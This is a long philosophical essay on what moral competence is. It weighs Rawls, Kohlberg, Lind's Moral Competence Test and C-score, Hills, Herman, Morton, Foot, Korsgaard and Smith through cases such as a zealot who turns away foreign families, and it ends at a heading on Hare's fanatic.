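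The fourth trait, sympathetic knowledge, may reintroduce values. Part of it is knowledge. A judge should have experienced many of the things that people care about and be able to imagine the others, so that a man who never wanted children can work out what losing custody would mean to a mother. A skilled torturer may also have and use this knowledge, but Rawls's judge must want to use it in a particular way. He is "both able and anxious" to discover what interests mean to the people who have them, and appraises each with the care "which he would give to it if that interest were his own".

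This excludes the torturer because of a moral failing. Giving everyone's interests the same careful attention is a value, and not everyone holds it. A slaveholder who refuses to imagine what it means to a slave to keep her children isn't short of intelligence or bad at weighing evidence. Rawls said people believe such habits of imagination are necessary for making *fair* decisions. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about obeying God, and only incidentally about fairness between competing interests, has been given no reason to count these habits as part of moral competence.

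Still, Rawls's requirement is much weaker than requiring correct verdicts, since a judge can consider both sides with equal care and then decide for either. Even the zealot might meet it, because he may have imagined a foreign family's winter in detail and has accepted the same fate for himself. If Rawls replies that nobody who had really imagined that winter could still drive the family out, he is inferring incompetence from a verdict, which he set out not to do.

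A judge's sympathetic knowledge also affects the principles Rawls arrived at. He proposed, for instance, that every claim merits satisfaction at first sight, and that people may refuse one only because it interferes with another. Judges selected for giving every interest a careful hearing would probably agree, so their agreement supports this less than it would if he had selected them for intelligence alone. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, finds the outcome more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed.

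Rawls took competent judges to be the people most likely to decide correctly, so he wasn't defending the formal view. His four traits are better understood as signs of an ability to tell right from wrong than as the ability itself. They are useful to defenders of the substantive view, who need a way to recognise good judges, but they don't help with the question that divides the zealot from the decent person. Rawls discarded any judgment on which competent judges disagree, because he thought confidence in it unreasonable. If the zealot and the decent person both count as competent and their disagreement is typical, his method has no judgments about foreigners to work with.

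### Kohlberg on structure and content

In 1964, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg defined moral judgment competence as the capacity to make "decisions and judgments which are moral", meaning that they rest on internal principles, and to act in accordance with them. Georg Lind quotes this definition in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly* (2021). It fits the formal view because it doesn't specify which principles, so the zealot who acts on his principles satisfies it.

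In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A druggist sells a medicine that might save her, for ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't lower it or let him pay later. Should Heinz steal the medicine?

Kohlberg distinguished the content of an answer, such as whether Heinz should steal medicine to save his dying wife, from its structure, the kind of reasoning behind it. One child says Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. Another says he should, because his wife's brothers would beat him if he let her die. These answers differ in content, but both children decide by asking who would punish Heinz. Two adults might also disagree. One thinks he should steal the medicine because anyone's life matters more than anyone's property, and the other thinks he shouldn't because other patients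 may need it just as badly. Both are looking for a principle that applies to everyone.

Kohlberg arranged the structures of moral reasoning in six stages. People reason first from punishment, then from their own advantage, the approval of others, respect for law, social agreements, and finally universal principles. Ranking the structures made a person's score depend on which considerations she thought important, even though the measure looks formal because it assesses her reasons and not her verdict. A lawyer who believes that the law must always prevail stays at the fourth stage because of what she values, however subtly she works out the consequences. Kohlberg acknowledged "a normative component" in his approach and accepted that he had to give a philosophical reason for thinking a higher stage better.

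It was also hard to keep verdicts out of the measurement of reasoning. In James Rest's Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire, people rate and rank ready-made considerations instead of producing their own. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, professionals in philosophy and political science got the highest scores, and they also largely agreed about what the people in the dilemmas should do. The developers added a measure of how often a respondent's choices match the experts' choices. Good reasoning may have led the experts to the same conclusions, or they may have shared a political outlook before they studied any dilemmas, and their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

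### Lind's Moral Competence Test

Lind thinks Kohlberg gave up his own definition of moral competence when he began to score people's answers against an external standard, rather than asking how well they judged by their own principles. Lind designed the Moral Competence Test to return to that definition. He describes moral competence as the ability to solve problems and conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion instead of violence, deceit or complying with others. The test covers one part of this ability, whether people can judge an argument by its moral quality when it supports the side they oppose. He reports that most people judge arguments mostly or entirely by whether they agree with the conclusion.

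Respondents read two stories. In one, as Roma Kriaučiūnienė and Lind present it in Ethics in Progress (2021), factory workers suspect the managers of listening in on them through the internal telephone system. Their union won't act without proof, so two workers break into the offices and take recordings that prove the suspicion right. Respondents say whether the two workers were right to do this, then rate six arguments for the break-in and six against it, from −4 (complete rejection) to +4 (complete acceptance). One argument for it is that most of the workers would approve, and another is that trust and personal dignity matter more than the firm's welfare. The six arguments on each side correspond to Kohlberg's six types of reasoning.

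The result is the C-score, the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the quality of the arguments explains. In a simpler example, four people rate four arguments instead of twenty-four, with one good and one poor argument on each side.

| Respondent | Good argument for | Poor argument for | Good argument against | Poor argument against | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 100 |
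| Ben | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Clara | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 20 |
| David | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 100 |

Anna gives both good arguments the same rating and both poor ones the same lower rating, so quality explains all the variation in her ratings. Ben accepts any argument that supports the break-in and rejects any that opposes it, regardless of quality.

Clara is influenced by both. Her average rating is 1, and her four ratings lie 3, 1, −1 and −3 away from it. Her total variation is the sum of the squares of these distances, 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. To find the part due to quality, we replace each rating with her average for arguments of that quality. Her good arguments average 2 and her poor ones 0, so the ratings become 2, 0, 2 and 0. Each of these is 1 away from her overall average, so their squared distances add up to 4. Her C-score is 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent comes from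 which side the argument is on.

David prefers the poor argument every time but gets the same perfect score as Anna, because squaring removes the difference between a rating that is too high and one that is too low. The formula measures how consistently a person's ratings follow the type of argument, whichever type they prefer. Six types can be ranked in 720 orders, and anyone who kept to one of those orders through both stories, rating each type the same every time, would score 100. That includes someone who thinks "they might get caught" is the best reason and appeals to human dignity are the worst.

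One reply is that David deserves his score. Lind defines moral competence as the ability to behave in accordance with one's own moral principles, and David does follow a principle, even if it is dreadful. Someone who holds the formal view strictly should accept this reply. But Lind also says the test shows whether people can judge arguments by their moral quality, and it is odd to credit David with that ability when he gets the quality wrong every time.

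The other reply is that people like David hardly exist. Lind reports that in study after study people prefer Kohlberg's types in roughly the order Kohlberg ranked them, and that people with higher C-scores show this preference more clearly. If so, people with high scores will usually be like Anna. This defends the test as a practical instrument, but it doesn't support the claim that competence consists in consistency, because it relies on people happening to consistently favor the better arguments.

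### The evidence for the test

Kriaučiūnienė and Lind checked a Lithuanian translation of the test on university students, whose number they give as 526 in one place and 654 in another. On average, the students most preferred arguments of types 5 and 6 and most firmly rejected types 1 and 2. They note that only one of the 720 possible orders matches Kohlberg's, so one person would produce it by chance 0.14 per cent of the time. The C-score correlated most highly with a preference for type 6 arguments and least with a preference for type 1.

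They count the prediction about order as fully met, but the students put types 1 and 2 the wrong way round, as respondents had in all the earlier studies. The 1 in 720 chance therefore applies to a slightly different order from the one they found. If either arrangement of the bottom two types counts as a success, the chance doubles to 1 in 360, which is still small. But schooling is a more plausible rival explanation than luck. Students who have learned at school that principles sound better than threats would rank the arguments in much the same way, whether or not they were good at moral reasoning.

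A third prediction was that people's ratings of neighbouring types would be more alike than their ratings of distant ones. This couldn't be tested on these students because their ratings of all six types were almost perfectly correlated. The students preferred the higher types but had rather low C-scores on average, which is some evidence that the score measures something besides that preference.

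Better evidence comes from attempts to fake the test. People can make their moral preferences look more advanced when researchers instruct them to, but Lind reports that such instructions don't raise their C-scores. We would expect this if the score reflects an ability, since people can't become good at arithmetic by pretending to be, but also if respondents don't know what the formula rewards. A better check would be to explain the scoring to them first and see who could then do well.

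Kriaučiūnienė and Lind also tried to teach the ability. Thirty first-year students discussed dilemmas in their English course, and their average score rose by 1.8 points, while a comparison group's average didn't change. They call this gain small and point out that the teacher wasn't fully trained in the method. With so few students, it is hard to conclude much either way. Lind advises against using the test to assess individuals and recommends it only for research and for evaluating teaching programmes.

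The way Lind validates translations also matters for whether the C-score is really formal. The formula ignores which arguments people prefer, but he accepts a new translation only if high scorers in that language are the people who most clearly prefer the higher types. If the highest scorers in some country all resembled David, the translation would be faulty by Lind's criteria.

### Whether ranking arguments is already a moral judgment

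Ranking an appeal to dignity above an appeal to popularity as a reason for breaking into an office is a moral judgment. Lind had experts in Kohlberg's theory review the arguments, but they could confirm only that an argument belonged to a certain type, not that the type was a good one. Someone who thinks loyalty to one's workmates is the highest duty could accept their whole classification and still reject the ranking.

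This objection applies only partly to the formula, because the formula doesn't use the order. But the formula's scores do depend on how Lind sorted the arguments. A respondent who believes that stealing is always wrong would give −3 to every argument for the break-in and +3 to every argument against it. He would get 0 for that story, just like someone who refuses to consider the other side. Yet he is applying a principle of his own and answering honestly, since he was asked how far he accepts each argument and he accepts none for theft.

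Lind could reply that a competent opponent of theft would still see that some defences of it are less bad than others. This is often true, and close to what the two teachers did when they marked essays. But reasoning well from *any* values doesn't require it. A person might think that once an act is theft, nothing said in its favour has any weight, much as McDowell thought that a friend's trouble silences the attraction of a party. Anyone who calls this a failure of reasoning is disagreeing with that person about morality.

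Lind's wider definition isn't neutral either, because preferring discussion to violence and deceit is a moral commitment. Kriaučiūnienė and Lind call the ability to judge opponents' arguments fairly a prerequisite for living in a democratic society. Many people would be glad to see schools teach this ability for that reason, but they would be valuing it partly because they value democracy, and a monarchist might rank it well below obedience.

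If the test did favour some values, scores might differ between people with different politics. Popoveniuc (2021), in *Moral Competence and Foundations of Moral Judgment*, lists several studies in which social conservatives scored lower, either on Lind's test or on a version of Rest's. This doesn't show bias, since conservatives in those samples might have reasoned worse or had less schooling. Gross compared Americans and Israelis and found that the differences shrank considerably once he accounted for education and social position, although he had only four groups of about fifty people. Trups-Kalne and Dimdins found lower C-scores among people who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity, but also among people who cared more about fairness, which doesn't fit a simple account of liberal bias.

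Faiciuc (2023) compared the C-score with a rival questionnaire in three studies and concluded that the rival may better reflect impartial benevolence, roughly an equal concern for everyone's good. This would be a defect in the C-score if moral competence includes caring about people impartially, but not on the formal view, which treats impartial benevolence as one of the values that a competent person might lack.

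The decent person could do well on Lind's test because she would only have to rate arguments, not produce them. She might recognise a good argument at once without being able to say what makes it good. The zealot could do equally well by giving due credit to a good argument for sheltering a foreign family, even if he then turned the family away.

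## Views that require both a capacity and some correct values

Few people would go to the zealot for moral advice, even if the zealot scored well on Lind's test, which suggests that a good moral judge needs some correct values as well as skill in reasoning. But having correct verdicts isn't enough to make someone a good judge either.

Suppose a man knows from long experience that his grandmother is nearly always right about moral questions, so he phones her whenever one comes up and repeats her answer. As long as he can reach her, he is as reliable as she is on any subject. Yet the good judgment seems to be all hers, and he would be no help without her. Someone who holds the substantive view can say that he doesn't grasp the verdicts he repeats, but then has to explain what grasping them would take.

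### What the reciter lacks

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), distinguishes knowing why something is wrong from understanding why. Suppose the grandmother tells the reciter that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. If he believes her, he knows that it is wrong and he knows why. To understand why, he must also be able to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why plagiarism is wrong;
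2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude that plagiarism is wrong from the fact that it is stealing;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, from a similar reason;
5. pick out the right explanation when he knows only that plagiarism is wrong;
6. pick out the right explanation in a similar case.

The reciter can probably follow a simple explanation, and he can answer "because it's stealing" when someone asks, but he has trouble with similar cases. When a politician reads out a speech that an aide wrote, she too is presenting someone else's words as her own, and he doesn't know whether this is stealing. Someone who understood what is wrong with plagiarism would notice that the aide agreed to it and was paid, and that audiences know about speechwriters, so nobody has been robbed or fooled. The reciter has to ring his grandmother, and her answer to this case won't help him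 with the next one. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up Hills's phrase that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas the reciter only has access to one. The definition of moral competence that Haas and colleagues use for language models would exclude him for a similar reason, since it requires appropriate answers to rest on morally relevant considerations.

This doesn't mean that the reciter should stop telephoning his grandmother. Hills describes a woman called Eleanor who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking it through, she accepts a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. One critic replied to Hills in a blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), that relying on such advice may be less than ideal without being in any way bad. That seems right, since a person with poor judgment does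 better to rely on someone else's than on her own. But the critic agrees with Hills that Eleanor gets knowledge at best, and we want a competent judge to have understanding. She might still get that from her friend. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can be a source of understanding when the two people work together and the listener doesn't simply defer. The reciter could ask his grandmother for her reasons and test them on his own examples, and after a few years he might no longer need her advice.

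Understanding can also come from a source that someone was lucky to find. Suppose a student reads in an accurate textbook that Stalin killed millions of people, but could easily have picked up a worthless one instead. Many philosophers would say that she was too lucky to *know* what Stalin did. Hills thinks she can still understand why he was evil if she can draw that conclusion from the killings and do the same in similar cases. The reciter has a much better source than she does, but he is less able to reason from what he learns.

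On Hills's account, the content of a person's moral views also matters, because nobody can understand why something is wrong unless it is wrong. The zealot has all six abilities, in a way. He can follow and give explanations of why the town may drive foreigners out, and he extends them to new cases, including his own. But if the town may not drive them out, there is nothing for him to understand. Similarly, because people born in June aren't fickle, an astrologer can't understand why they are, however fluently he explains it.

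By this standard, the zealot fails only on the subject of foreigners. He may still understand why he ought to repay a debt. Hills's conditions apply to one moral claim at a time, but competence covers a wide range of cases, so anyone who bases an account of competence on them has to say how much of morality a competent person must understand.

Unlike the reciter, the decent person judges new cases correctly, but she can't explain her judgments in her own words or pick out the right explanation. If all six abilities are necessary, she doesn't understand why even her best judgments are right. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks Hills's conception is too narrow. On her account, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, which the decent person has. Sliwa also argues that Hills can't account for the importance of first-hand experience.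 A man who has been through an eviction may understand better than before what is wrong with evicting people, even if he explains it no better. Sliwa still needs to explain why the reciter, who can find out right from wrong by telephone, lacks the ability she describes. Presumably the ability has to be his own, which again raises the question of what makes it his.

For competence at judging, the third and fourth abilities seem to me the ones that matter, because they let a person go on judging without help. Explaining a judgment helps other people and is often good evidence that the judge didn't just guess, but we can get that evidence in other ways, such as by changing the facts of a case. Hills later considered, in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?* (2024), whether understanding might be more like seeing, which would bring her closer to McDowell.

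### Literacy

The philosopher Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, compared moral competence to reading. By moral literacy she means a basic, learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and to use it in judging and acting. Chomsky's comparison was with speech, which children pick up by living among people who speak their native language. Reading almost always has to be deliberately taught, and Herman thinks that moral literacy doesn't arise naturally from social life either.

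Like Hills, she denies that knowing facts is enough. Someone who can name and date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi isn't musically literate. The reciter would be in the same position if he memorized all of his grandmother's verdicts.

Moral literacy also lets people go beyond their teachers, just as a child who has learned to read can read books that nobody at her school has opened. Herman cares about this because people get their first values from their surroundings, and while some of these values are decent, others come from unjust institutions. The character they grow up with may not be adequate to what morality will require of them. In Twain's Hannibal, a girl would have learned from the preacher that God approved of slavery, and from her mother that it is cruel to take a small child away from its parents. If she was morally literate,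 she could use the second lesson to see that something was wrong with the first.

Herman expects the standard of competence to be the same in different communities, although people can exercise the skill only in a "local idiom". If one town buries its dead and another burns them, a morally literate person from either town can tell a respectful funeral from a contemptuous one at home, but may not be able to at first in the other town. Her view therefore allows a great deal of variation in moral practice.

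Moral literacy is a capacity for *knowledge*, and nobody can know something false. This makes it unlike reading, which looks like a purely formal skill because people can read nonsense as fluently as truth. A lawyer who spoke the moral idiom of Hannibal beautifully and used it to defend slaveholding would lack some moral literacy in Herman's sense, but not necessarily all of it, because literacy comes in degrees. Herman grants that people can dispute how much of it someone needs to count as literate, and that the amount may not be fixed.

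### Well-meaning people who make a mess of things

Morton (2006) argues in *Moral Incompetence* that many people with good principles and ordinary intelligence handle moral problems badly. If moral competence requires both some correct values and some skill, good principles and ordinary intelligence may not supply enough of both.

One of his examples is George, whose friend Michael needs a job and asks him for a reference. George promises to write that Michael is the best person for it, and Michael leaves on a hiking holiday. Then someone asks George whether he would also write for Wilma, a younger colleague. George is reviewing some superb work of hers at the time, and he says he would be delighted and would write that there couldn't be a better person for the job.

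He soon realises what he has done. He and Michael were also once lovers, and George believes in keeping his personal and professional lives apart, so he thinks he shouldn't have agreed to write for Michael at all. He wonders whether the earlier promise takes precedence, and whether it matters that Michael needs the job more. He also wonders whether the promise about Wilma is less binding because he made it to her friend, and whether he could write more strongly for her and lie to Michael about it. Morton tentatively suggests that George should give the stronger reference to the better candidate and tell both of them that he is taking back his promise, because nobody should make promises like that. George ends up doing something worse, though not awful, because the better options don't occur to him or because he imagines badly how the others will react.

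George's principles are mostly sound, and he isn't stupid. He thinks that people should keep their promises, be fair to candidates and not let an old love affair influence a reference. Morton acknowledges that George may lack foresight in general. But he may instead foresee most things well and miss only the signs that he will later have reason to think he acted unfairly or inconsiderately, in which case his failing is specifically moral.

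Morton explains how this is possible by comparing moral problems to riding a unicycle. Some people with enough balance to walk a tightrope can't ride one, and neither can some well-coordinated people, while a few people with only average balance and coordination learn in half an hour. Riding takes a particular combination of abilities, and someone can be good at each without being able to combine them. Morton doesn't think there is a special moral faculty, just as there is no special unicycling faculty. Moral problems require people to manage complicated information, imagine other people's situations, understand their own motives and decide when a principle should give way. A person who is normally good at all of these may be bad at using them together when someone else's rights are at stake.

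Morton admits that in most real cases it is almost impossible to tell a specifically moral failing from a general one. He turns to people whose general abilities were not in doubt, such as Woodrow Wilson, who was outstandingly intelligent and a gifted administrator. The League of Nations was largely Wilson's idea, and he persuaded reluctant allies to accept it after the First World War, but he couldn't get his own country to join. Morton thinks that the Senate would have accepted a compromise, and that Wilson was too sure of his cause to consider one seriously or to see that his opponents had principles too. But there are other possible explanations, since Wilson was tired and ill by then and may have misjudged the politics. Morton says it doesn't matter if he has the history wrong, because the pattern is familiar. It probably is, but then Wilson only illustrates Morton's claim. To support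 it, someone would have to find people who do worse on moral problems than on other problems of the same complexity.

Morton's skills for dealing with complexity depend on some moral content, although he takes people's values as given and a defender of the formal view might therefore see him as an ally. They are skills at finding a morally acceptable way out, which we can't recognise without such content. A George who didn't mind lying could tell both candidates that he ranked them first and then write whatever he liked. He would deal with his problem faster than the real George, but not competently in Morton's sense. Morton says that moral issues are about treating one another fairly, decently and honourably, and that he doesn't know a less loaded way to put it.

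The substantive view can also accommodate George, by treating him as someone who gets hard cases wrong. But his case shows that "some correct values" is a modest qualification. Morton thinks nobody is fully competent, because everyone will sooner or later face a moral problem that is too hard for them.

### Clasping one's hands three times in an hour

Defenders of the formal view still have to say what is wrong with the essay about killing patients whose surnames begin with Q, and Philippa Foot offered an explanation based only on what moral words mean.

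In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) summarises, Foot began with pride. A man who thinks his pumpkin has won a prize can be proud of it, but if he learns that someone else's pumpkin won, he can't intelligibly go on being proud that he won. He also can't be proud of just anything he does. It makes no sense for him to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless there is some special background, such as that he has had a stroke and this is his first success in weeks.

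Foot thought that moral judgments have limits of the same kind. Suppose someone says that everyone has a duty to clasp their hands three times an hour, and praises people who do it. We would wonder whether this was a game. He could convince us that it wasn't by connecting the practice with something that matters for human good or harm, for instance by explaining that clasped hands show strangers that one isn't holding a weapon. If he can't make any such connection, Foot thinks his view isn't a moral view at all, not even a mistaken one.

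A year earlier, Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, had made a similar point about rudeness. Behaviour is rude, roughly, if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. A man who says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't believe this could offend anyone, is talking about something other than rudeness, not expressing a surprising opinion about manners. He can stop using the word and refuse to discuss etiquette, but if he does discuss it, he can't decide for himself what counts as evidence. Similarly, Foot didn't know what it could mean to call something a duty without trying to show why it mattered. If people insisted that nobody should look at hedgehogs by moonlight, but agreed that the rule was pointless, it wouldn't be a moral rule however strictly they kept it.

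Foot was arguing against Hare. Midgley reports in *Is "Moral" a Dirty Word?* that Hare held a man's moral principles to be simply the universal principles he acts on, and that Foot replied that someone might act on a principle of never treading on the lines of the pavement. Hare thought that people with such principles would be very odd but not impossible. This disagreement matters less for competence than for the theory of meaning, because nobody in difficulties should ask the hand-clasper what to do, whether he has an absurd morality or none.

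A more serious worry is that Foot is turning the morality of her own time and place into a definition. She thought this was a reason to look for the limits carefully, and used Nietzsche as an example. He wanted there to be more suffering, but we recognise him as a moralist because he connected suffering with strength and individuality. If he had praised it for putting lines on people's faces, we wouldn't understand him. Foot thought a definition that excluded Nietzsche would be a bad one.

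Foot's argument supports a modest version of the mixed view, on which a competent judge reasons well and starts from considerations that have some recognisable bearing on human good and harm. The Catholic, the utilitarian and Nietzsche all meet this condition, but the essay about the letter Q does not, even though it is consistent. Foot later held that a man who rejects morality can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", although she never gave up the idea that morality has a definite content. Kantians hope to derive that content from good reasoning itself. If they can, it need not be a separate requirement.

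### How much content, and who sets it

If the minimum comes from the meaning of "moral", as Foot proposed, we can apply it without first settling any moral disputes. The decent person easily meets it, since she is concerned with broken promises, cruelty and sick neighbours. The zealot probably meets it too. He may say that foreigners must stay out because people who share ancestors and customs look after one another better and are braver in a crisis. This is a poor reason to let a family freeze, but he is appealing to recognisable goods, as Nietzsche did.

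Foot thought that some people put themselves outside moral discussion. One was a man who thinks that torture is permissible because he counts nothing as harm except harm to himself. She compared him to someone who tells a meeting that a plan is "best" and afterwards announces that he meant best for him. The zealot is different, because he cares about his neighbours and accepted exile when his own rule required it. He can agree that freezing harms the foreigners but deny that this harm gives anyone a duty to take them in. That denial looks like a moral mistake rather than a misuse of the word "harm".

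We could choose a stricter definition that excludes him, but he could choose a different one. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, sorts the features philosophers have attributed to morality into formal ones, such as universalizability, and material ones, such as being about benefit and harm. He thinks the word's meaning varies enough to undermine arguments that assume one definition. And if a community's customs decide what counts as moral, its more powerful members may influence the decision. Herman makes this complaint about Hume's ethics, imagining rules on which giving spare change to a beggar doesn't express moral concern but giving to an organised charity does. People will find reasons for such a distinction, and sometimes they will have invented them afterwards.

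Counting the zealot as morally competent doesn't endorse his code, since "moral" here means only "pertaining to morality". But people drawn to the mixed view usually want to say that he is a *bad* moral judge, and they can't base that on a minimum drawn from the meaning of the word. Under such a minimum, either he qualifies as competent or his judgments about foreigners aren't moral judgments at all.

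If the minimum instead consists of a few moral truths, including that anyone's suffering is some reason to help them, the decent person still passes and the zealot fails in the way people expected. He makes moral judgments, but he makes them badly because he is wrong about something basic.

Such a view has to specify which truths belong in the minimum. Foot's later work suggests one. *Philippa Foot: A Snapshot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes her view that nobody counts as practically rational without recognising that what protects and sustains human life matters more than what is merely pleasant. She based this on facts about how human beings live. The zealot might well agree when the lives are those of townspeople. To count him as lacking moral competence, we have to add that foreigners' lives matter too, which he disputes. This is the substantive view's circularity on a smaller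 scale. A short list of basic truths will attract more agreement than a complete morality, but agreement was not a reliable guide to what was right in Hannibal.

It is also hard to say how long the list should be. If it is too short, the zealot counts as morally competent, and if it includes every correct value, the mixed view demands as much as the substantive view. Herman's comparison with reading suggests limiting the list to the values a person needs in order to discover her other moral mistakes. A woman who believes that grown children owe their parents complete obedience may be wrong, but she can find this out if she takes it seriously when such children tell her how miserable they are. The zealot has decided in advance that nothing a foreigner says about his own suffering creates a claim on anyone, so he dismisses the testimony that could correct him. This would help explain why years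 of honest thought have done so little to improve his views.

This seems to me the best answer for someone who holds the mixed view, but it isn't neutral. An inquisitor might say that heretics' complaints are only further evidence of their heresy, and that listening to them corrupts judgment. We have to say he is wrong, and we can't justify that by appealing to what words mean. The answer also implies that many of the adults in Hannibal, who discounted what slaves said about slavery, fell below the minimum on the most important moral question in their lives, though they could still have been good judges of a quarrel between two white farmers over a fence.

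## Does good reasoning lead to decent values?

The adults in Hannibal who discounted what slaves told them may simply have reasoned badly. If so, nobody would need a list of basic moral truths to find fault with them. If flawless reasoning always led to decent values, whatever values a person was raised with, then every flawless reasoner would be competent on both the formal and substantive views, though the two views would still define competence differently. The zealot must then have made a mistake that nobody has spotted, and the mixed view's extra requirement of correct values would be redundant, because flawless reasoning would already lead to them. But if flawless reasoning can end in cruelty, some people will be competent on one view and not on the other, and anyone looking for a competent adviser has to choose between the views.

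Real people reason imperfectly, and someone halfway through a long argument may be further from the truth than someone who never began it. The decent person who can't explain her judgments would also remain a hard case, since she might have good values without reasoning her way to them. Still, how far apart the two views are depends more on whether good reasoning leads to decent values than on any other question.

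### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing every human being. Her argument, which develops one of Kant's, has roughly six steps:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once they ask, they can't act on the desire without taking it to be a reason.
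2. To decide whether it is one, a person relies on some idea of who she is, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity. A woman who thinks of herself as a psychiatrist takes her patients' secrets to be something she may not repeat.
3. She could give up being a psychiatrist, but she couldn't give up needing some practical identity, because that need comes from being human.
4. Her identities can give her reasons only if it matters whether a being like her has reasons to live by. She must therefore value her own humanity.
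5. Reasons can't be private. If her humanity is a source of reasons, it is a source of reasons for other people too, and theirs is for her. **This is the step critics reject.**
6. She must therefore value everyone's humanity.

Korsgaard doesn't think that acting on a principle is enough to make someone moral. An egoist acts on a principle that covers the interests of his whole life, other people act on the law of their family or nation, and the zealot acts on the law of his town. Her third and fourth steps are meant to show that the zealot can't stop at that law. She makes the point against communitarians, who think that people need close ties to a particular community. Someone who argues that life is meaningless without such ties has given a reason that applies to all human beings, not only to his neighbours. The zealot argues similarly when he says that people who share ancestors look after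 one another better. If he thinks it matters that people have a home, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter for the family in the snow.

He could answer that the family needs a home too, but that their own people should provide it. So even if he must value his own humanity, the argument can't show that the family has any claim on him without its fifth step. Korsgaard admits that consistency doesn't establish that step. Consistency requires him to grant that their suffering gives *them* reasons, just as his gives him reasons, but both sides could accept this and stay in conflict forever.

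Korsgaard draws on Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only its speaker could possibly understand, because nothing would then distinguish using a word correctly from merely thinking one had. She thinks reasons are similar, since a person who takes something to be a reason must be able to be wrong about it. She writes that "it takes two to make a reason", although the two may be parts of one person, one that lays down a rule and one that obeys or disobeys it. She thinks that if a person can bind herself in this way, other people must be able to bind her too.

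Korsgaard's examples are more persuasive than the comparison. When a student asks a teacher for a meeting, they usually look for a time together, rather than each consulting private reasons and announcing the result. Someone who hears her name called and walks on will feel she owes an explanation. And if a stranger torments someone who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", the stranger will realise that he would resent it and think his own tormentor ought to stop. Korsgaard thinks he has then recognised an obligation to stop.

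Stern (2011) writes in *The Value of Humanity* that critics have dismissed this part of the argument more brusquely than any other. John Skorupski objected that an egoist's reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense, since other people can understand them and even agree that they are good reasons *for him*. Thomas Nagel made a similar complaint. The objection seems right, since two chess players can understand each other's reasons completely without having any reason to help each other win. Likewise, the tormentor can understand every word of his victim's plea without thereby having a reason to stop. In a footnote, Korsgaard describes other people's demands as candidates for being reasons, which implies that they can be rejected.

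The fourth step has critics too. Skorupski asked why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if human beings were worthless. A woman might spend her life protecting a forest without thinking that she or anyone else mattered. Stern suggests that Korsgaard would find it just as mysterious for a forest to have value in itself. He thinks her argument can work up to this point, on its own terms, if we grant her other arguments against value of that kind. In Korsgaard's later paper *Valuing Our Humanity*, the step is that people express the value they place on themselves when they treat what is good for them as good absolutely.

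The argument also leaves open whether humanity is really valuable, even if we have to value it. Korsgaard responds by denying that anyone could detect value from outside a human point of view. Whether or not she is right, the question matters less here, because if every good reasoner had to value everyone, the zealot would have to as well, even if humanity weren't really valuable.

*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* defends a qualified version of the fifth step by appealing to sentiment instead of the publicity of reasons. It holds that to value one's own perspective is already to value other people's. This may be true of most of us, but if it depends on feelings that some people lack, it won't show that reasoning leads everyone to decent values.

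Even if every step of her argument worked, Korsgaard would have shown only that everyone matters. She says that exactly which obligations people have is a topic for another day. Two people who value all of humanity might still disagree about assisted dying, so her conclusion would exclude the zealot but wouldn't show which of the two is the better judge.

### Smith's prediction of agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith claimed that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

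On Smith's account, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it. That version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires fit together as well as they can. Suppose a father wants his daughter to choose her own career but wants his son to take over the farm. On reflection, he may find that he values the freedom to choose, and drop his plans for his son. The account allows for differences in taste, because a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. A wine drinker and a beer drinker may have reason to go to different bars, and each can agree that the other is going to the right one.

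Smith expected agreement for two main reasons. First, people who argue about what someone has reason to do usually assume that they can't both be right, which would be odd if each were only reporting what followed from her own desires. Second, moral argument has sometimes produced wide agreement, as it has about slavery. He thought we can often trace persistent disagreement to something other than good reasoning, such as deference to a religious authority.

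The first point shows at most what people assume when they argue, and that assumption might be false. The second is hard to separate from other explanations. Argument persuaded many opponents of slavery, but the slaveholders of the American South gave it up because they lost a war. Their great-grandchildren learned at school that slavery was wrong, much as Twain had learned from preachers that it was right.

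Smith also considered a successful criminal who believes he has reason to get rich however much he harms others. Smith called him intellectually arrogant for keeping this opinion when almost everyone who has thought about the matter rejects it. That may be a fair criticism of some criminals, but it would also have applied to a lone abolitionist in Hannibal, and it wouldn't apply to the zealot, whose neighbours mostly agree with him. If we count only the opinions of people who reason well, we already need to know which values good reasoning leads to.

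Smith thought that if fully rational people wouldn't agree, the kind of reasons people think they're arguing about wouldn't exist. He didn't claim to have proved that they would agree. The best evidence for this would be agreement among people who started with very different views, had the same information, and weren't pushed to agree by armies or schools, but there are few such cases in history.

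### Hare's fanatic

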